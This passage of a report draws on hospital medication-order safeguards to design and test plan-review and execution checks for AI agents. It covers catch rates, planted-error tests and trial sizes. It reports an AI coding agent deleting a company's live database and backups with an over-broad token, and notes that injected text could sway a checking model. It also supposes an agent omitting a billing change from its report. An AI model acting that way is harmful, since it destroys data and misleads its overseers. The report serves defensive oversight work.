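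MEDIC rewrites the doctor's instructions and doesn't judge the treatment, so it is closer to the old transcription step than to a pharmacist's review. Ordinary language models made more errors in this rewriting than the rule-based software that pharmacies already used. The team therefore trained a model on pharmacy data, including 1,000 expert-annotated examples, and added limits based on pharmacy guidelines.

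A larger model trained on 1.5 million prescriptions matched the pharmacists' wording more closely than MEDIC did. But when pharmacists checked for clinically important errors, they found 50% to 400% more in the other language models' output than in MEDIC's. As with CAREAgent's scores, similarity to a reference text was a poor guide to safety.

In the pharmacy's production system, MEDIC reduced near misses by about 33%. A near miss here is an error that pharmacists are supposed to catch before the patient receives the directions. Bayati uses near misses as a proxy for errors, which is valid only if pharmacists keep catching the same share of errors.

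Suppose the old system made 300 errors and pharmacists caught 240, so 60 reached patients. With MEDIC, they catch 160. If they still catch 80% of errors, the total has fallen to 200, and only 40 reach patients. But if MEDIC's neat wording has made pharmacists less watchful, there could still be 300 errors, with 140 reaching patients. A fall in errors is the more likely explanation, because pharmacists who examined MEDIC's directions for errors found relatively few. Counting the errors that reached patients would show which explanation is right.

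Under its contract for the Utah trial, Doctronic has a second language model review every conversation for quality and safety, in addition to the physicians' review. This check would continue for every patient in phase three, but it may miss the same errors as the first model, and it relies only on the patient's answers and the pharmacy record.

### Which prescriptions would clinicians hand over?

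LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs whether they would support an AI prescribing without anyone signing off on each decision. Three-quarters of the clinicians were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was higher only for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Respondents could answer "neutral", so not everyone who didn't support the idea opposed it.

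Utah's trial mostly falls into this best-supported category, but support was lower for patients who take several drugs or have several chronic conditions, and many of the trial's patients may be among them. Pavelle says that people often return to renew a second or third drug, and that many older Americans have several chronic conditions.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and called a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. The survey specified calibrated confidence, meaning that when a system is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time. The help clinicians wanted also depended on why the AI was unsure. If several treatments were reasonable, 71% wanted to see the options side by side. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 37% wanted that, and 47% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation.

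Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measures clinicians' opinions rather than safety, and they could be wrong about the risks. Some may have been thinking of their own liability, which was the main concern in their written comments.

### From every order to a sample

Once physicians stop approving each renewal, the AI's decision to refer a patient becomes the main check before the pharmacy's. In the first five months, physicians wanted more information on 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. In phase three, such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians would review no more than a tenth of them afterward. By comparison, staff changed or stopped only 1.4% of the simple hospital orders that Mayo Clinic's rules would have released. The gap is large enough to matter, even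 though asking for more information isn't the same as rejecting an order.

The AI also refers some patients unnecessarily, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would save some patients a wait, but the AI could also approve some requests that physicians agreed needed a closer look. State officials have said they are in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

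A sample can't protect most individual patients, but it can reveal a fault that keeps recurring. How quickly depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and physicians review 10% of them, or 200. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of renewals, the chance that at least one case appears in the sample is:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

A fault in one renewal out of 100 has an 87% chance of appearing in the first month's sample, so physicians would probably see it that month. The chance falls to 18% for a fault in one renewal out of 1,000. That rarer fault would affect two patients a month, and physicians would take five or six months, on average, to find it, even if they recognized it every time it appeared in the sample.

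The full reviews in the first two phases are also too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 250 patients were injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. With 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.24%, which is still 24 injuries per 10,000 patients.

Even those limits assume that someone would find out about every injury. Doctronic has to report the harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who is hospitalized two months after a renewal may never tell the company. Hospital staff in Sydney reported very few of the serious errors, even though they worked where the errors happened.

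The published results also don't compare these patients with others who renewed the same drugs in the usual way. Ordinary renewals can be careless too, so the AI could miss some problems and still be safer. The state plans to measure whether patients take their medicine more regularly, but most measures of benefit are scheduled for the later phases. A clinician in the survey warned that doctors who no longer receive refill requests may lose track of which patients are due for a visit. This problem would be especially hard to detect.

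## How should a plan stage for agents be designed and tested?

Hospitals have refined the medication order and its checks over decades, but agent designers can copy only the parts that suit an agent's work. Differences between the two settings make a plan stage less useful for agents in some ways and more useful in others.

### What carries over from hospitals?

Hospital medication orders draw on a limited list of drugs, and most have a known range of safe doses, so software can flag a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin without knowing anything else about the patient. Closing customer accounts has no such range, because closing 200 might be routine at one company and a disaster at another. This weakens the case for checking plans with general rules, although a company can write its own rules for tasks it repeats often.

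Pharmacists train separately from doctors and are accountable for the orders they approve. A model that checks a plan may have been trained on much the same data as the planner, is often given the same text, and faces no consequences for its mistakes. That weakens the case for using a second model as the only checker, because both models may miss the same errors.

Medication orders rarely contain hostile text, but agents read emails and web pages that an attacker may have written. This strengthens the case for settling the plan before the agent reads such material. It is harder to decide whether the checker should read it, because hidden instructions could cause a checking model to approve a bad plan, but a checker that sees nothing the agent found may lack information such as who owns a file.

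People ask agents for almost anything, so no form can have a field for every detail that matters. Software therefore can't easily tell whether a plan is complete, which weakens the case for automatic plan checks. But open-ended requests are also easy to misread, so there is more reason to show the plan to the person who made the request.

Speed is another reason to check in advance. An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A nurse needs minutes to fetch and prepare a drug, which leaves time for someone to intervene by phone. But a fast agent can produce more plans than anyone can read carefully, so people should probably review only those that could do serious damage.

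An agent's next step often depends on what it finds, which weakens the case for a complete plan at the start. Doctors have a similar problem and usually examine the patient before writing the order. An agent can likewise begin with read-only access and write a plan only for the steps that change something. However, the planner may then read an attacker's text before it writes the plan.

Software can also reverse many of an agent's actions, while a nurse can't take back a tablet that the patient has swallowed. If a company can restore a closed account in a minute, the case for checking the plan is weaker. It remains strong for payments, emails and permanent deletions.

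### A plan for removing inactive accounts

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "remove the inactive customer accounts". "Inactive" could mean no recent login or no recent purchase, and "remove" could mean closing the accounts or erasing their data. The agent searches the customer database without changing it and then writes this hypothetical plan record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop paying a monthly fee for customers who no longer buy anything |
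| Exact targets | The attached list of accounts in the live database, with each account's number, customer name and last login. Nobody has logged in to any of them for two years |
| Action | Close the accounts without erasing any data |
| Limits | Leave out any account with an unpaid invoice or an open order. Change no other records |
| Expected count | 212 of 9,480 accounts |
| How to undo it | Reopen the accounts. The agent will close and reopen one account first to test this |
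| Expiry | 5 p.m. today |

The purpose lets the manager question the rest of the plan. Here the purpose is to drop customers who no longer buy, but the agent chose accounts by login, and some customers may order by phone. A hospital experiment offers indirect support for recording the purpose. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, 34 of 120 test orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 8 of 120 with a tool organized around the reason for the drug. The tool also accounted for the individual patient, so a purpose field alone would probably achieve less.

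A plan should list its targets by name as well as by ID number. In April 2022, staff at Atlassian, which makes workplace software, tried to remove an old app from customers' sites. One team gave another the IDs of the entire sites instead of the app, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. The deletion software accepted both kinds of ID. Atlassian says colleagues had reviewed the script but checked which command it called and how, not what the IDs referred to. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. No AI agent took part, but someone reviewing an agent's plan could easily make the same mistake.

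The model should write only a database query, and that query should select the accounts. Then nothing a customer has typed into a notes field can add accounts to the list or remove them.

An expected count helps when a query is too broad and matches 4,000 accounts instead of 200. It probably wouldn't have helped Atlassian, because a list with one app per site would be as long as a list of sites. Ideally, the manager should guess the count before seeing it, since almost any number can look reasonable afterwards.

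Limits should cover the situation that results from an action. Cucina (2005), in *The Forgotten Med*, describes a 78-year-old woman whose doctor stopped her frequent blood-sugar checks because the readings had become normal, forgetting that she was still receiving long-acting insulin. Four days later, she was unresponsive from low blood sugar, though she recovered after treatment. Stopping the checks looked harmless by itself. Cucina recommends testing the whole set of orders that would result from a change, using rules such as "no insulin without blood-sugar checks". The limit on unpaid invoices and open orders applies the same principle to the customer accounts. Cucina also warns that interactions between such rules become hard to predict as their number grows.

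The undo instructions have to work for the route the agent takes. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway, whose website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the same 48-hour delay for the programming interface. Atlassian's script also had a recoverable mode, but staff ran it in the permanent one. Atlassian (2022) later committed to making recoverable deletion standard on all its systems.

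Finally, an approved plan doesn't limit what an agent can do. On a developer's machine, the PocketOS agent found a long-lived access token that covered the company's entire account. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, recommend judging an agent's risk by everything it could reach if its controls failed, not only by what its assigned work permits. For the customer accounts, the safest design gives the agent a login that can close accounts but can't erase them.

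Some hospitals remove dangerous options in the same way. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can kill if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine, so these hospitals' software offers only injection into a vein. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) advises hospitals to use such absolute blocks rarely, for orders that are never right.

### What would each check catch?

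Suppose the manager reads the plan, and software then compares each action with it before the action takes effect.

| Error | Plan check by the manager | Execution check by software |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "inactive" to mean no login for 30 days and lists 4,100 accounts | Likely to catch it, from the definition or the count | Misses it, because every action matches the plan |
| The list includes customers who order by phone and never log in | Catches it only if the manager thinks of them | Misses it |
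| The numbers refer to whole companies instead of single accounts | May catch it if the list shows names | Misses it if it compares only numbers |
| The agent erases accounts instead of closing them | Misses it, because the plan is correct | Catches it |
| The agent closes a 213th account | Misses it | Catches it |
| A customer places an order after the manager approves the plan | Misses it | Catches it only if it looks for open orders again |

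The phone customers are the hardest case, because the plan is clear and the agent follows it exactly. A column showing each customer's last order would reveal them, but someone has to think of adding it. The agent could instead close ten accounts, wait a few days for complaints, and then close the rest. That doesn't require anyone to foresee the error, but it works only if the affected customers notice and complain in time.

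### When does a plan check do more good than harm?

In a hypothetical example, agents carry out 1,000 tasks with no checks, and 20 cause harm, 12 through capture errors and 8 through execution errors. A plan check catches 60% of the capture errors, or 7.2, but the plan stage also adds 3 harmful errors. Some might come from plans that went out of date, and others from reviewers who made good plans worse. An execution check then stops 70% of the execution errors, or 5.6, but none of the new ones.

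| Harmful tasks per 1,000 | Capture errors | Execution errors | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Plan stage | 4.8 | 8 | 3 | 15.8 |
| Plan stage and execution check | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 10.2 |

An execution check without the plan stage would leave 14.4 harmful tasks, fewer than the plan stage alone would leave. But without an approved plan, the software could enforce only fixed rules, such as a ban on erasing accounts, so it might stop fewer than 70% of harmful tasks.

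More generally, let *C* be the number of tasks in which capture errors would cause harm, *p* the share of that harm the plan check prevents, and *N* the number of harmful errors the plan stage adds. The plan stage reduces harm only if:

*p* × *C* > *N*

In the example, 0.6 × 12 is 7.2, which is more than 3. The check would break even at a catch rate of 25%.

Reviewers may not catch even 25% of capture errors. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a coding session, only 13.6% of testers refused it. If reviewers caught errors in plans at that rate, they would prevent 1.6 harmful tasks while the plan stage added 3, raising the total from 20 to 21.4. The check also becomes less useful as planners improve. If capture errors harmed only 4 tasks in 1,000, a 60% catch rate would prevent 2.4, but the plan stage would still add 3 unless the new errors it introduces also became rarer.

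A reviewer's correction prevents no harm if the agent then departs from the plan, so *p* has to measure harm prevented and not just errors noticed. *N* may be highest in the early weeks, as it apparently was at the Sydney children's hospital, where dangerous ordering errors rose in the first 70 days. A company should also weight harms by severity before comparing the two sides, because a plan stage that prevents two permanent deletions and delays ten routine reports is probably worth having.

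### Planting dangerous orders

The quickest way to estimate a check's catch rate is to feed it deliberate errors. The Leapfrog Group has run such a test for American hospitals since 2008. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live ordering system. A prescriber then orders drugs for them, many of which would be dangerous, and records every warning that appears. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, 2020). To meet the standard, the software must warn about at least 60% of the test errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026).

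The test also includes harmless orders, because otherwise a system that warned about everything would score perfectly. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these orders. The 2025 version adds drug combinations whose risk is so low that a warning would only distract the doctor. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare for specific ones.

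Classen and colleagues analyzed results from 2,314 hospitals.

| Dangerous test orders that set off a warning | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 54% | 66% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and duplicate drugs | 70% | 86% |
| Advanced checks, such as diagnoses and laboratory results | 30% | 46% |

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent scores average about 75%. Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018, so some of the improvement may come from a change in which hospitals took part. The gap between basic and advanced checks is clearer. In 2018, software caught 98% of allergy errors but only 33% of drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis. Automatic checks on agents may have the same weakness, catching most errors visible in the plan but missing many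 that depend on a customer's circumstances.

The test measures whether a warning appears, not whether the doctor heeds it. Classen and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable injuries, but those hospitals may also have been safer for other reasons.

Co and colleagues show why each hospital has to test its own system. They examined one company's drug-safety database, which scored 94% at its factory settings. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 averaged 66%, with scores from 24% to 100%. Hospitals choose which warnings to switch on and how severe a problem must be to trigger one. The factory version displayed every possible warning, so 94% isn't a sensible target for a working hospital. But the wide range means a vendor's result is a poor guide to how well the product works after installation. In 2024, scores within one group of 16 hospitals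 ranged from 26% to 89%, even though all 16 used the same software.

A company could test its plan check in the same way, using its own permissions and settings in a copy of its systems. The test plans might include a list with the wrong kind of ID number, as at Atlassian, or a list that includes a customer with an open order. The company could add sound plans to measure false alarms. It should count how many harmful actions would have gone ahead, not just how many plans the checker flagged, and repeat the test whenever the model or the settings change. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for medication ordering at least once a year, because their performance can drift.

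Small tests give only a rough estimate of a checker's catch rate. If a checker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate on similar errors could be from about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same observed rate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. A test with planted errors also can't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary work, so it can estimate *p* but not *C* or *N*.

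### Counting orders that doctors take back

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, estimated how often wrong-patient orders occur by searching hospital records for orders that a doctor placed for one patient, cancelled within ten minutes, and entered for another patient within the next ten minutes. The team phoned the people involved soon afterwards and confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

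Using this measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

These events were common enough for Adelman and colleagues to run a randomized trial of two safeguards. They assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened. The third had no extra check. The click reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-entered order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

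Typing probably works better because it is harder to do without thinking. The phone interviews from the first part of the study support this explanation. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that interruptions accounted for 81% of wrong-patient orders and clicks on a neighbouring name for only 11%. A doctor returning from an interruption may not remember whose record is open, and has to look at it to type the patient's initials.

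The typing added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. In a later trial, wrong-patient orders occurred in about 90 of every 100,000 sessions. At that rate, a 40% reduction would prevent 36 errors per 100,000 sessions, and the typing would take 183 hours, or about five hours of clinicians' time for each error prevented. Clinicians would have corrected all 36 themselves, since the method counts only orders they took back. The real benefit is any reduction in unnoticed errors, which the trial couldn't measure.

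The later trial also shows why sensible-looking safeguards need testing. A federal safety guide had recommended that doctors have only one patient's record open at a time. Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records. The two groups had nearly the same error rates, 88 and 91 per 100,000 sessions, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Patient photographs look more promising. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of these errors when a child's record had a photo, though photos were not assigned at random.

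Spector and colleagues extend the method to other mistakes, such as an order that a doctor cancels and re-enters with a different dose. In one year at their hospitals, clinicians cancelled 1.8% of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes. In 29% of those cases, they re-entered the order for the same patient with one detail changed. Some changes aren't corrections, because a new test result may have arrived in the meantime. The researchers therefore interview clinicians within six hours to find out whether the change corrected a mistake.

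Agents' logs could support a similar measure. If someone reopens an account that the agent closed an hour earlier and then has the agent close a different one, the agent probably chose the wrong target. The company could ask a sample of these users soon afterward what happened. Agents often undo and retry their own steps, so the count should include only reversals that a person requested. The count would miss unnoticed errors and irreversible actions, which are likely to be the most harmful.

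The typing safeguard could also be adapted for agents by requiring the manager to type "212" and "live database" before approving the plan. This could help the manager notice that they had skimmed the plan or confused it with another, but a manager who had forgotten the phone customers would type the same words and approve it. Nobody has shown that the benefit extends to plans, and the typing might become a habit if people had to do it for every task.

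### Introducing the plan stage in random order

Tests with planted errors and counts from logs don't show whether a plan stage reduces harm in ordinary use, and few studies of agents address that question. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert evaluations.

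A company that intends to introduce a plan stage everywhere can copy the staged design from the Sydney children's hospital. With 24 teams, it might switch three randomly chosen teams to the plan stage every two weeks. A new model release during the rollout would then affect both the teams that have the plan stage and those that don't.

With agents, software can also assign each task to an arrangement at random, which would be awkward in a hospital. The company could randomize the plan check and the execution check separately, giving four combinations, to measure what each contributes. But the same people would switch between arrangements, and what they learned from reading plans could affect how they worded requests when there was no plan to read. Assigning whole teams to a single arrangement avoids most of that problem.

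Either way, the trial needs many tasks, because harm is uncommon. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of tasks that cause harm without and with the checks, the number of tasks needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

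| Fall in harmful tasks | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | About 2,300 |
| From 2% to 1.58% | About 15,600 |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | About 23,500 |

The first row is close to the combined effect of both checks in the hypothetical example, and the second row is the effect of the plan stage alone. Most experiments on plan checks have used between 45 and a few hundred tasks, far too few to detect either effect.

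Assigning whole teams increases the required sample size further, because tasks within a team tend to be similar. In a simple comparison of teams, it is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per team and *ρ* measures how similar those tasks are. With 100 tasks per team and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the factor is about 2, so the figure in the first row would rise to about 4,600. A staged rollout needs its own calculation, which also depends on the number of steps and how much harm varies over time.

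Voluntary reports would miss most of the harm, so reviewers should examine the actions in a random sample of tasks from both groups, preferably without knowing which tasks had a plan check. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend examining the whole sequence of actions, because the final result can look plausible even when a step was bad. For example, an agent might report that it closed 212 accounts without mentioning that it also changed a billing record.
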